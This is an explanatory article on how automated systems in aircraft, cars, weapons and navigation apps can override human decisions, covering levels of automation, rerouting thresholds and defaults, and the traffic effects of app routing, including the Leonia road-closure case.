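# When automated systems override human decisions: navigation apps, aircraft, cars and weapons

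## What does it mean for a machine to override a person?

Many cars, aircraft and weapons have automatic systems that can change or block the decisions of the person at the controls, and some can act in that person's place. Navigation apps change the route mid-drive. Some airliners limit how steeply their pilots can bank, and some fighter jets automatically pull away from the ground. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have debated since at least the 1970s how much of this power a machine should have and how a person should be able to take it back.

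Most such disagreements are small. Suppose a driver on a country road moves towards the centre line, without signalling, to give a cyclist room. The car has lane-keeping assistance, which tracks the road markings with a camera and steers the car back when it strays. It takes no account of the cyclist, so it turns the steering wheel a little towards the cyclist, against the driver's hands. The driver grips harder and holds the car where it was.

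To override is to replace another party's decision with one's own. On that road, the machine overrode the driver, and a second later the driver overrode the machine. Engineers use the word for both. A "pilot override" is something the pilot does to the machine, while an "automatic override" is usually something the machine does to the person, so a sentence that leaves out who overrode whom can mean either. Authority is the power to make one's own command take effect when person and machine disagree. The driver had authority here because a firm grip was enough to override the machine.

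If the driver had been asleep, the same tug on the wheel would have corrected an unintended drift, and probably everyone would have been glad of it. The camera's picture of the road is much the same whether the car is drifting or the driver is steering deliberately, which causes much of the trouble with these systems.

### From advice to takeover

A machine intervenes least when it only advises. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a study for the US space agency NASA, gave the example of the ground-proximity warning system, which alerts the crew to terrain but leaves the manoeuvre to them. Advice can greatly improve safety. Billings reported that accidents in which crews flew aircraft into the ground while still in control of them fell sharply after airlines began fitting the system in 1975.

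One step up is action by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the person agrees. In action by exception, the machine acts unless the person objects in time. The two can look almost identical on a screen, with the same message and the same pair of buttons. But if the person doesn't respond because they are busy, confused or out of the room, the machine does nothing under consent and goes ahead under exception.

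Limits work differently, because they begin with a command from the person. The machine resists when a person tries to cross a soft limit, but the person can still cross it with deliberate effort. A hard limit is one that the person cannot cross with the ordinary controls while the system works normally. Billings found both kinds in the airliners of his day. Pilots of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 could override its protections by applying extra force to the controls. Pilots of the Airbus A320 could exceed certain angles only by switching off parts of the flight-control computers or by flying below the values at which the protection switched off. He also found both kinds in fighters. The American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 let its pilot go further, though its handling grew steadily worse.

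At the top of the scale is takeover, in which the machine assumes full control for a time, whatever the person is commanding.

| Field | System | Place on the scale | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated weapons | An air-defence battery that selects a target and waits for an order to fire | Action by consent | Withhold the order |
| Navigation apps | A prompt that switches to a faster route unless the driver declines | Action by exception | Decline in time |
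| Cars | Lane-keeping assistance | Soft limit | Steer through the resistance |
| Civil aircraft | The A320's limit on bank angle | Hard limit | Nothing with the ordinary controls; switch off part of the system |
| Military aircraft | Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Takeover | Cancel the manoeuvre, where the design allows it |

The order is only rough. A takeover that the pilot can cancel with one switch is far more dramatic than a hard limit, but it leaves the pilot with more authority. A single product can also fall at several points on the scale, depending on its settings. For example, an air-defence battery may have one mode in which it waits for an order and another in which it fires unless somebody stops it.

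### Where the scale comes from

The idea of grading machine authority comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles fitted with cameras and mechanical arms for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. Divers were reaching depths where the work was too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to do it alone, so a person and a computer would have to divide much of it. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

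There are ten levels. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 article on air traffic control, set them out in a form that they credited to Sheridan's publications of 1976 and 1992. In slightly plainer words:

1. The machine gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The machine offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
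6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. It decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants.

At levels 2 to 4 the machine only advises. At level 5 it acts if the person consents, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it. From level 7 up the person has no say beforehand, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), argues for an additional level, 6.5, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it, with no chance of a veto. This notice is useful even without a veto, because a pilot who gets a second's warning of a violent pull-up can at least brace for it.

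The ten levels don't include soft or hard limits. They describe a machine that chooses an action and a person who may or may not get to judge it, whereas a limit checks an action the person has chosen. The scale, which was built for undersea robotic arms, therefore needs extra steps to describe an airliner.

Billings, writing about aircraft, relied mainly on a distinction between management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation pursues the goals the pilot has given it but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. His example was the A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enabled it. He believed this was the first use of the principle in an aircraft. Under management by exception, the flight computers can fly the whole mission as programmed unless the pilot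 steps in. Billings leaned towards consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what comes next. But he also saw that people who must press "yes" many times a day may stop reading the question, and he said that researchers did not yet know how to prevent this.

Management by exception is much older than the computer. Dekker and Woods trace it to writers on factory management, among them Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should see only condensed reports, with an assistant marking whatever was unusually good or bad. In the mid-1970s engineers applied the idea to machines, giving the assistant's role to a computer. The analogy is imperfect because an air traffic controller with two converging aircraft can't spend an afternoon on the exceptions, as Taylor's manager could.

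In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the main revision of the ten levels, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. It divides a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets each stage have its own level of automation. A ground-proximity warning system rates high on the first two stages and lowest on the last. The original single scale classes it only as "advice", which hides how much the crew depends on the system to detect a mountain. The revision matters for override because a machine can influence a decision without acting, by controlling what the person sees.

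Even four ladders assume that at any moment one party or the other has the last word. In some experimental cars the two are blended. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review designs in which the steering command that reaches the wheels is a weighted sum:

u = λ·h + (1 − λ)·c

Here h is the driver's input, c is the computer's, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the driver's share of authority. If the driver steers 10 degrees left while the computer steers 2 degrees right, the wheels turn 7 degrees left at λ = 0.75 and 1 degree left at λ = 0.25. Some designs fix λ and others vary it with the driver's condition. At λ = 0.25 the driver's input still affects the steering, but a driver who wanted 10 degrees and got 1 would surely say that the car had overridden the command.

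According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank did not mean the levels as design guidance, though critics have faulted them for failing to provide it. Designers used the idea anyway. The design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has a section on levels of automation in its chapter *Automation*.

### Four questions to ask of any system

A driver or pilot can learn from a system's place on the scale roughly whether the person or the machine has the final say, but not what to do in the next few seconds. For that, it is more useful to know what triggers the machine, how long the person has to object, what action stops it, and whether it can start again.

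A trigger is nearly always a threshold, such as a distance to a line or a number of seconds to impact. If the threshold is too cautious, the result is nuisance activation, in which the system intervenes when there is no danger or earlier than the person needs. Dekker and Woods argue that the problem involves more than tuning the threshold carefully. They distinguish an anomaly, in which something in the process has departed from the normal, from an exception, in which whoever is in charge is not handling the anomaly well. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but they are an exception only if neither crew is dealing with it. Sensors detect anomalies well and exceptions poorly. In the cyclist example, the system mistook an anomaly for an exception, because the car was near the line but the driver was handling the situation.

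A person may have minutes to object to a machine's decision or no time at all, and more time is better up to a point. Dekker and Woods put working controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a planned system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. The controllers faced a double bind. Stepping in early was hard to justify because little had gone wrong yet, and it reduced airspace capacity and added to their work. But if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. The simulations cannot show how often this would happen in service, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who has a limited time to veto a decision.

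A person may stop a machine with a firm grip, a button, a spoken command or a circuit breaker behind the seat. Overriding one intervention is different from disengagement, which means switching the function off so that it can no longer act. Billings noted that, if the principle of consent is taken to its logical conclusion, pilots could be said to consent even to the yaw damper, which steadies the aircraft's nose against side-to-side swinging, because they can disable it. By that standard, almost everything would count as consent. A person who must give up the whole protection to refuse a single action has a much worse choice than one who can refuse that action and keep the rest.

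People tend to overlook how an automated system restarts after a person overrides it. The designers of an experimental undersea arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s planned for this carefully. The operator could take over from the computer at once by pulling on the control stick, or press a stop button, after which the arm did nothing until the operator signalled what to do next. The lane-keeping function on the country road, by contrast, stayed active after the driver overrode it and could pull again, without waiting for a signal, the next time the car neared the line.

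### Authority and responsibility

Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. In traditional aviation, it went with authority. Billings took it as an axiom that the pilot in command bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and he pointed out that US regulations give that pilot essentially unlimited authority to fulfil it. He reasoned that a pilot who must answer for the flight must command it, that commanding requires being involved, and that being involved requires information.

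Automation can break that chain at any link without changing who is responsible. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Some of these operators have formal authority that they cannot use. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could barely see what the process was doing and did not know how their intervention would interact with the machine's corrections. They often let faults escalate. They were still allowed to step in, but it is hard to say that they had much authority of a kind that would justify blaming them.

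A hard limit is the clearer case, because the person has no power to exceed it. If a pilot needs, once in a career, to exceed the limit to avoid a collision, the ordinary controls will not allow it, yet the pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. Billings concluded that hard limits put designers, rather than pilots, in the position of "ultimate command". The designers made the decision years earlier, for every flight. That may well be safer if pilots exceed limits by mistake far more often than they need to exceed them on purpose. Billings did not claim to know which approach was safer, and he warned that such emergencies are so rare that evidence for either would be hard to find.

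## How does a navigation app decide to change a driver's route?

A navigation app doesn't control the steering, so a driver can always ignore its directions. But it can override the route the driver chose at the start by changing the directions partway through the trip. A driver who doesn't know the area well enough to notice the change will turn left when told to, unaware that the original route went straight on.

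An app may change the route because the driver has left it, or because the app has found a faster one while the driver is still following the original. The two cases feel very different to the driver, but the app's calculation is much the same.

### Finding the fastest route

A navigation app treats the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are links. Each link has a number called its weight, which is mainly the time a car will probably take to drive it. The fastest route is the chain of links from the car to the destination with the smallest total weight.

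Suppose a driver wants to get from A to D. The motorway takes 10 minutes from A to B and 15 more from B to D. An older road takes 12 minutes from A to C and 18 more from C to D, and a link road between B and C takes 3 minutes. The textbook method, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start. It finds that B is 10 minutes away and C is 12. It continues from B, the nearer of the two, and reaches D in 25 minutes and C in 13, which is slower than going straight to C. Reaching D through C takes 30 minutes, so the method chooses the motorway. A national road network has millions of junctions, so commercial systems need faster methods to solve the same problem.

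Getting the weights right is harder. Williams (2011), a Google engineer, announced in *You've got better things to do than wait in traffic* that Google's phone navigation would start using current and historical traffic to choose among its candidate routes. Until then, it had picked the fastest route without regard to current traffic. Williams described a trip across New York on which the app avoided a jam on one motorway by sending him along another, and he was pleased that he "didn't even have to know" about the jam.

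The app needs both live and historical data because a driver may not reach a distant stretch of road for another forty minutes. Live speeds show how traffic is moving there now, but the queue may have cleared or doubled by the time the car arrives. Records from the same hour on earlier days are often a better guide to conditions on arrival, but they can't account for a crash that happened this morning. Predictions should therefore rely more on live data for the roads just ahead and more on historical data for roads further away. Each link has different weights for different times, and the app should use the weight for the car's expected arrival time at that link.

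Google's live data includes more than 5 million traffic updates a second and over 10 million reports a day from drivers about things like crashes and roadworks, according to *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026).

Google Maps can weigh fuel use, the simplicity of the route and road conditions as well as travel time, according to Google's help page on eco-friendly routes. It recommends the most efficient route when the arrival time is roughly the same as on the fastest one. Drivers who care only about time can turn off the fuel preference.

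During the trip, the app repeats the search from the car's current position. Suppose a crash happens while the driver is between A and B, and the predicted motorway time from B to D rises from 15 minutes to 27. The link road and the older road together take 21 minutes, so leaving the motorway at B would save 6 minutes. If the app receives the crash report a minute after the car has passed B, it is too late for the driver to take that exit and save the time.

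Mapbox makes navigation software that other firms build into their own apps. According to its *Route updates and rerouting*, the software refreshes the current route every five minutes by default. It looks for alternative routes separately. Once the car passes the fork where an alternative would have begun, that alternative is no longer valid and the software requests new ones.

### When the driver leaves the route

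An app detects that a driver has left the route by comparing the car's estimated position with the line of the route. Mapbox's software then requests a new route automatically, unless the app's developer has turned that function off.

When a driver overrides the app by leaving its route, by accident or on purpose, the app adjusts only to the car's new position. The destination and the weights stay the same, and the basic calculation does not record that the driver refused a road. If the quickest way from the new position is a U-turn back to the old route, the app will suggest it. Someone who left the motorway deliberately, perhaps to avoid a junction they dislike, may have to refuse the same suggestion at several turnings before the old road stops being the fastest.

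A navigation app keeps the goals it was given when it recalculates a route, and those goals matter more in a lorry than in a car. Google's *Navigate large vehicle routes*, a guide for developers, explains that its software keeps the vehicle's dimensions when it recalculates after a missed turn, a closure or heavy traffic. Without them, a driver who missed a turn could get directions under a low bridge. However, Google's *Provide turn-by-turn navigation for large vehicles* warns developers that traffic can make the route on the driver's screen diverge from the one the company planned. Google's *Plan a route* describes the same approach more generally, saying that the software keeps trying to match the best route to the planner's objectives as conditions change. A haulage firm can therefore insist on a route that is legal for a tall lorry, but it can't assume that the lorry will take the exact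 roads its planner chose.

A navigation app can also get stuck recalculating the route. McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps navigation glitch is driving Android Automotive users crazy*, reported that Google Maps was rerouting endlessly in some cars with Google's software built in. A Polestar 2 owner first described the fault, other Polestar owners confirmed it, and a Honda owner had a similar experience. Resetting the system did not help. The owners ruled out the most obvious cause, a bad satellite position, which can make an app place the car on the wrong road and repeatedly register it as off the route.

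### Why a small saving is not enough

A driver who is following the route hasn't prompted a change, so a faster alternative should save enough time to justify switching. It often doesn't, because the estimated saving is the difference between two uncertain predictions of travel time.

Suppose that the estimated saving has a standard error of 5 minutes, which means roughly that it is usually within 5 minutes of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the app has no other reason to favour either road, then the probability that the new route really is faster is

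P = Φ(g / s)

Here g is the predicted saving, s is the standard error, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A predicted saving of 6 minutes gives Φ(1.2), or about 88%. A predicted saving of 2 minutes gives Φ(0.4), or about 66%. A driver who took every two-minute offer would lose time on about one in three of them and make a lot of extra turns.

Those figures describe a single comparison, but an app that checks every five minutes makes twelve in an hour, and one error can be enough to produce an offer. If an alternative is exactly as slow as the current road, and the standard error is the same, each check has about a 34% chance of showing a saving of 2 minutes or more and about a 12% chance of showing 6 or more. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false offer during the hour would be 99% with a two-minute threshold and 77% with a six-minute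 one. Real errors persist from one check to the next, so the true figures would be lower, but a threshold that looks cautious for one check can still make a false offer fairly likely over a whole journey.

The makers that publish a threshold have chosen different ones. Harley-Davidson, whose motorcycles can have built-in navigation, requires a new route to be at least five minutes faster. Magic Lane's *Better route detection*, another guide for app developers, requires a saving of more than five minutes, and the feature works only for cars and lorries on a route calculated to be the fastest. An older version of Mapbox's software, described in *Faster-route detection*, counted an alternative as faster if it took at least 10% less time than remained on the current route.

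The two rules set the same five-minute threshold when 50 minutes of driving remain. With 10 minutes left, however, the 10% rule accepts a saving of one minute, which is mostly noise. With three hours left, it requires a saving of 18 minutes, so it would reject a fairly certain saving of 12. The fixed rule avoids both problems, but it would never reroute a commuter who is ten minutes from home and could save three.

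Neither rule measures uncertainty directly. When two routes share a road, any error in the prediction for that road affects both totals equally, so only the uncertainty on the stretches where they differ matters to the comparison. A short detour around a well-measured jam could justify a low threshold even on a very long trip, while two quite separate roads across a region would need a high one. None of the three makers' documents describes a threshold that varies in this way.

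Google's navigation help page gives no threshold. In the Android Central forum thread *Faster route in google maps android auto*, a user wondered whether Maps waits until an alternative has been faster for several minutes before it alerts the driver. The user was only guessing, but this would be a reasonable design, because an error that makes the alternative look faster is less likely to last through several checks.

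When the prediction is wrong, a driver can lose much more time than the new route was supposed to save. Android Central's *Is anyone else sick of this unreliable Google Maps tool?* describes a 50-mile drive home that should have taken a little over an hour. Maps warned of a fifteen-minute delay ahead and recommended an exit. The writer took it, the app rerouted him again, and the trip took two and a half hours, partly because so many other drivers had followed the same advice. He estimated that staying on his original route would have saved him an hour. One trip doesn't show how often this happens, and drivers can't time the route they didn't take.

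### What happens if the driver does nothing

Once an app finds a route that passes its threshold, it can ask the driver before switching, or switch and let the driver object. Most of the argument about rerouting concerns this choice.

Google (2013) introduced the feature on Android phones in July 2013, promising that Maps would alert drivers to a better route and reroute them. That September, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Mobile Adds Dynamic Re-Routing* (2013) described a prompt that let the driver take the new route or stay on the current one. TNW's *Google Maps for Android and iOS now alerts you* (2014) reported that the alerts arrived on iPhones the following February. These early descriptions suggest that the app changed the route only with the driver's consent, but none specifies what happened if the driver ignored the prompt.

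Later accounts describe Google Maps changing the route unless the driver objects. According to a column in Macworld, the iPhone app briefly shows a Dismiss button while a progress bar fills across the screen, and a driver who doesn't tap it in time gets the new route. Android Central also reported that Maps switches unless the driver cancels quickly enough, and one of its readers asked why accepting the change had to be the default.

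Drivers should touch the screen as little as possible, which is a reason to switch routes automatically if most of them want the faster route. But some drivers won't notice the prompt. Under consent, they stay in the queue they were already in, whereas under exception they end up on a road they didn't choose and may have had good reason to avoid, such as a narrow lane if they are towing a caravan.

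Another Android Central reader, a motorcyclist, had this problem on trip after trip. He rides with gloves on, both hands on the handlebar and his phone in a pocket, and hears the directions in his helmet. He couldn't tap Dismiss, so he kept having to stop to get his route back. Although he formally had a veto every time, in practice the app was working at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the machine acts and then informs the person.

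Google's help page says that voice directions will mention a better route, but it lists no setting for automatic rerouting and doesn't explain what happens if the driver ignores an offered route. The evidence that Maps takes the new route unless the driver declines it therefore comes from journalists and users, and it may not apply to every version. In the Android Central forum thread, users reported that the prompt appeared on the phone but not in Android Auto, the software that displays a phone's apps on a car's screen. One user who occasionally checked the list of alternatives during a long drive sometimes found a faster route but never got an alert.

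Waze, which Google also owns, is not much clearer. According to Waze's *View alternate routes*, a driver who receives a suggestion can tap "Rerouting" to follow it or "No thanks" to stay. The page doesn't explain what happens if the driver taps neither. One Android Central reader complained that Waze often rerouted them without their knowledge, while another insisted that it had never changed their route. The page's British English version, *View alternative routes*, omits "No thanks" from its instructions for CarPlay, Apple's equivalent of Android Auto.

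Other makers document their settings more precisely. TomTom's *Continuous replanning*, for example, describes three modes that an app developer can choose from.

| Product and setting | What the system does with a faster route | Who makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Harley-Davidson, Automatic | Switches to it | The machine |
| Harley-Davidson, Manual | Shows a pop-up to accept or reject | The rider |
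| Harley-Davidson, Off | Makes no suggestion | The rider, in advance |
| TomTom, Automatic (the default) | Switches to it and notifies the app | The machine |
| TomTom, Manual | Waits for the app to select it | The app's developer |
| TomTom, UnreachableOnly | Switches only if the road is blocked or the battery won't last; otherwise waits | The machine in those cases, the developer in others |
| Magic Lane | Reports it to the app and never switches by itself | The app's developer |
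| Mapbox, older version | Doesn't look for one unless the developer turns detection on | The app's developer |

Harley-Davidson leaves the choice to the rider. Sygic, which makes a phone navigation app, also lets users accept faster routes automatically or turn the suggestions off. TomTom, Magic Lane and Mapbox give the choice to the programmer, who may or may not pass it on to the driver. The sample code in Mapbox's older guide loads alternative routes as soon as the software reports them, without prompting the driver or checking whether the routes passed the 10% test. If a developer copied that code unchanged, the app would change routes without ever asking the driver.

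TomTom's UnreachableOnly mode is probably the best compromise in the table. If the road is closed, or an electric car will run out of charge, the driver loses little from an automatic change because the original plan is no longer possible. If the change would only save a few minutes, the app can wait for the driver's answer.

Drivers can also give a more useful answer when they know how the routes differ. A message such as "six minutes faster" doesn't mention a toll or a narrow bridge. Daniel announced in March 2026 that Google Maps would start describing the trade-offs of alternative routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a quicker one with a toll. Drivers have little time to consider these trade-offs, though. Magic Lane's software withdraws an offer if the car leaves the stretch that the two routes share, if an even better route appears, or if the traffic changes and the advantage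 disappears. Drivers must accept a new route before the next fork, and they may have only until a progress bar finishes to object to one.

### How drivers hold to a route

Lifehacker Australia found that neither Google Maps nor Apple Maps had a "don't reroute me" button, and drivers have come up with substitutes.

The most popular workaround is to add stops along the way. An answer on Google's help forum to Tennant (2019) recommended intermediate stops to steer the app towards a route that it didn't offer by default. This works because each stop splits the search into separate legs, and the app has to finish one before starting the next. In the earlier example, a stop on the motorway between B and D would keep the driver on the motorway even after the crash. But the app can still change the route between any two stops. iGeeksBlog's *I finally stopped Google Maps from changing my shared route*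 counts this as an advantage, since drivers don't want to be directed into a barricade. Placing stops closer together gives the app less room to change the route, but would presumably cause more trouble if one of them were on a closed road.

Drivers can also tell the app in advance to avoid a type of road. Google Maps, for example, has a setting to avoid tolls, which makes the app favour toll-free routes but doesn't rule out toll roads. The setting can't keep a driver on a particular road, so it doesn't help someone who is happy to use motorways in general but wants to stay on the current one.

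A more drastic method is to cut off the app's data. Macworld's columnist suggested downloading an offline map and blocking the app's access to the mobile network. Without traffic updates, the app can't detect that another road has become faster or warn the driver about a crash ahead. Lifehacker Australia listed similar measures, up to and including aeroplane mode, which also blocks calls and messages. All of these are forms of disengagement, and the driver loses the whole traffic service.

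Undoing the change afterwards is often easier. In Google Maps, a driver can open the overview of alternatives and tap the original route to restore it, ideally while parked. A driver who knows the way can also ignore the new directions and keep going, as one of Lifehacker Australia's readers recommended. After each missed turn, the app calculates a new route from the road the driver preferred. This method requires no settings, but it only works for drivers who know the way, and they need the app least.

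Waze has tried to make drivers less likely to disagree with its routes in the first place. In July 2026, Berkovich (2026) announced in *Waze rolls out new customization features and more Gemini updates* that the app would suggest routes based on a driver's previous trips. Someone who tends to choose motorways over streets with many stops will see motorways first. The driver can still pick another route or turn personalisation off in the settings. The announcement doesn't mention any change to what happens when a driver ignores a prompt during a trip. Past trips are also imperfect evidence of preference, because a driver who has followed Waze's directions for years has mostly taken routes that Waze chose, and may rarely have taken the ones they would have preferred.

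### When drivers could not end a Waze route

All of these methods work only if the app responds to the driver's commands. For several months in 2026, the X on the car's screen, which should end navigation with a single tap, did not work for some drivers who used Waze through Android Auto.

JasDmw (2026), in *Android Auto Waze Cancel Function*, a 17 May post on a Lexus owners' forum, wrote that the cancel icon changed when touched but nothing else happened. *Tapping X via Android Auto not responding*, a post on Waze's own forum, reported that the route continued after the tap. Tom's Guide's *Waze sur Android Auto* collected complaints from owners of Toyota, Honda, Chevrolet, Cupra and Lexus cars, with phones by Google, Samsung and OnePlus. Playtech's *Waze întoarce Android Auto împotriva șoferilor*, drawing on a report by the car site Autoevolution, noted that the button still worked normally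 in some combinations of car and phone. Playtech dated the first complaints to March. About three months later, Google had asked affected users for more details but had not announced a date for a fix.

Drivers could still end the route in other ways. JasDmw cancelled it by voice, while others opened Waze on the phone or tapped the X repeatedly until it worked. Tom's Guide and Playtech pointed out that handling the phone or tapping repeatedly takes a driver's eyes off the road, and they advised drivers to stop first. The fault therefore pushed drivers towards handling their phones, which Android Auto exists largely to prevent.

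The driver controlled the car throughout. A driver who gave up on the X could ignore the voice and drive home, and the only consequence would be more unwanted instructions. The change in the icon was arguably the worst part of the design, because it showed that the screen had registered the command even though the app had not carried it out. A driver who glanced at the icon and looked back at the road would have had good reason to believe the route was over, until the next instruction came.

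## What happens to traffic when an app reroutes many drivers at once?

When thousands of drivers follow the same advice from a navigation app, they change the traffic conditions the advice was based on. They can congest the faster road, as well as streets whose residents have never used the app.

### Why the best route for each driver isn't the best for all

Suppose 4,000 drivers go from a suburb to a city every morning. The highway always takes 30 minutes. A side street takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. Drivers keep switching to the side street as long as it is faster, so they stop when 2,000 of them are using it, because 10 + 2,000/100 = 30. Everyone's trip then takes 30 minutes, the same as if the side street didn't exist.

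The British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop described this state in 1952. Traffic engineers call it user equilibrium: no driver can save time by switching, because every route in use takes equally long and no unused route is quicker. Wardrop contrasted it with what engineers now call the system optimum, the split that gives the lowest average time. With x drivers on the side street, the total number of minutes is

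T(x) = x(10 + x/100) + 30(4,000 − x)

which is smallest at x = 1,000.

| Drivers on the side street | Minutes by side street | Minutes by highway | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 30 | 28.1 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 1,500 | 25 | 30 | 28.1 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The two answers differ because drivers don't consider the delay they cause others. Each driver who joins the side street adds a hundredth of a minute to the trip of everyone already there. When 2,000 cars are on it, a new driver saves no time and delays the others by 20 minutes in total, whereas with 1,000 cars the driver saves 10 minutes and delays the others by 10 in total.

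Nobody is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium, but the optimum is hard to maintain because any one of the 3,000 highway drivers could save ten minutes by switching routes. An app that serves each driver separately would tell them to switch.

When drivers each choose their own fastest route, a new road can make everyone's trip longer, as the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers have two routes, each made up of a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. One route starts with its narrow road and the other ends with it. The drivers split evenly and take 65 minutes. If the city then builds a link between the two midpoints that takes no time to cross, every driver will use both narrow roads, and the trip will take 80 minutes. A driver who returned to one of the original routes while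 the others stayed put would need 85 minutes. An app that shows thousands of commuters a connecting lane that only locals knew about could have much the same effect as building one.

### When too many drivers have the app

The table also suggests what might happen as an app spreads. If only the app's users know about the side street, the first 1,000 users bring traffic to the optimum by accident, and each saves ten minutes. The saving disappears by the time the app has 2,000 users.

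*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), a simulation study from the University of California, Berkeley, similarly found that traffic performed better when 30–60% of drivers followed dynamic routing. The study also used a model from epidemiology, in which a congested road can "infect" others and later recover. The rate of spread relative to the rate of recovery was lowest when 40% of drivers had dynamic routing. These percentages probably depend a lot on the road network.

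Delayed information makes the congestion worse. If the app's latest data shows an empty side street and all 4,000 drivers receive the same advice, the ten-minute road will take 50 minutes. *Towards a Socially Optimal Multi-Modal Routing Platform* (2018) argued that trip planners were reactive, since drivers changed their plans only after congestion had formed. This was a hypothesis about Google Maps, whose routing method is not public. Better predictions would reduce the swings in traffic.

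Drivers who switch navigation apps to avoid congestion may well end up on the same roads, because different apps often suggest similar routes. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated traffic in which some vehicles followed routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. The services' routes overlapped with one another by 68–97%, but with the simulator's own fastest routes by only 57% on average.

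### How much traffic do apps push onto local roads?

Complaints are common, but it is hard to measure how much traffic the apps cause because nobody can observe the same town without them. City Monitor reports that traffic on minor British streets grew by more than a quarter between 2009 and 2019, against about 10% on motorways and A roads. Navigation apps spread over the same period, but other changes, such as more delivery vans, could also explain the growth. City Monitor also describes simulations by Alexandre Bayen's team at Berkeley in which drivers who took shortcuts clogged the minor roads and the main roads stayed clogged.

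Rerouting can also reduce air pollution where people live. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated traffic and air pollution in the Swiss village of Schattdorf and rerouted 0%, 5%, 10% or 15% of vehicles in every six-minute interval. When the rerouted share rose from 0% to 5%, nitrogen dioxide at people's homes fell and a pollution hotspot covering several streets largely disappeared. Higher shares changed almost nothing, because the vehicles with a faster alternative had already switched. The result comes from a single run in a village chosen for its several parallel routes, and a village with one main road would gain little.

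Travel time also leaves out safety. Joop's *Gps-navigatie maakt wegen en straten onveiliger, jaagt overheid op kosten*, a Dutch article, cites British figures for 2024 showing that country roads carried 45% of traffic but had 60% of road deaths. That makes them about 1.8 times as deadly as other roads for the same amount of traffic, so taking one to save two minutes might not be worth the risk, even for the driver.

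### How towns have fought back

The best-known case is Leonia, a New Jersey borough a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reported that apps regularly steered thousands of cars a day through the borough, which had 18 police officers. The mayor put the extra traffic at 8,000 vehicles, according to CBS News.

In January 2018 Leonia closed 60 streets to non-local drivers at rush hour, with a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail. The borough could not command the apps, but it could change the rules that their maps had to reflect. The police chief said the aim was to work with the apps and "put these streets out of play", Courthouse News reported. This seems to have worked without much policing. The borough's attorney told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia never enforced the ordinance, yet *Roads for Residents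 Only* (Brazeal, 2018) relayed reports of calmer streets, along with complaints from shops that were losing customers.

Jacqueline Rosa, a commuter from a nearby town, sued, and the state's transportation department joined her. On 30 August 2018 the court declared three Leonia ordinances void. In a later opinion in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, the judge explained that New Jersey law requires the state's approval for any local traffic rule that has any impact on a state road (Bariso, 2018). The ban stopped drivers from turning off Grand Avenue, a state road, and Leonia had not obtained approval. Leonia argued that the court should strike out only the streets that met Grand Avenue, but the judge invalidated the ordinances entirely. According to CBS News, Leonia also had to take down its signs and notify Waze and other apps that the streets were open.

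The August ruling settled who had authority over the streets, but not whether an app may send traffic down them or whether a ban with state approval would be lawful. In September Leonia passed two replacement ordinances. One covered streets away from the state road, and the other, which Leonia planned to submit to the state, covered streets that met that road.

The Dutch municipality of Altena has used a similar ban more recently. Joop reports that it closed roads in four villages to through traffic during the morning peak, added speed bumps and narrowed lanes.

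Other towns have tried to make the shortcut slower. Fremont, California, lengthened red lights on a road that commuters used to avoid the freeway. ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* reported early signs of a drop in traffic, but one driver said the road was still much faster for her. In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018), Kelcie Ralph, a planning professor at Rutgers University, recommended narrower and one-way streets for Leonia, which would lengthen the trip until apps stopped suggesting it.

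If the town in the two-road example slows the side street by ten minutes, only 1,000 drivers will use it, which is the optimal number. But their trip will now take 30 minutes, like everyone else's, so the street will be quieter for residents without saving drivers any time. A toll that drivers valued at ten minutes would produce the same split and also raise money for the town.

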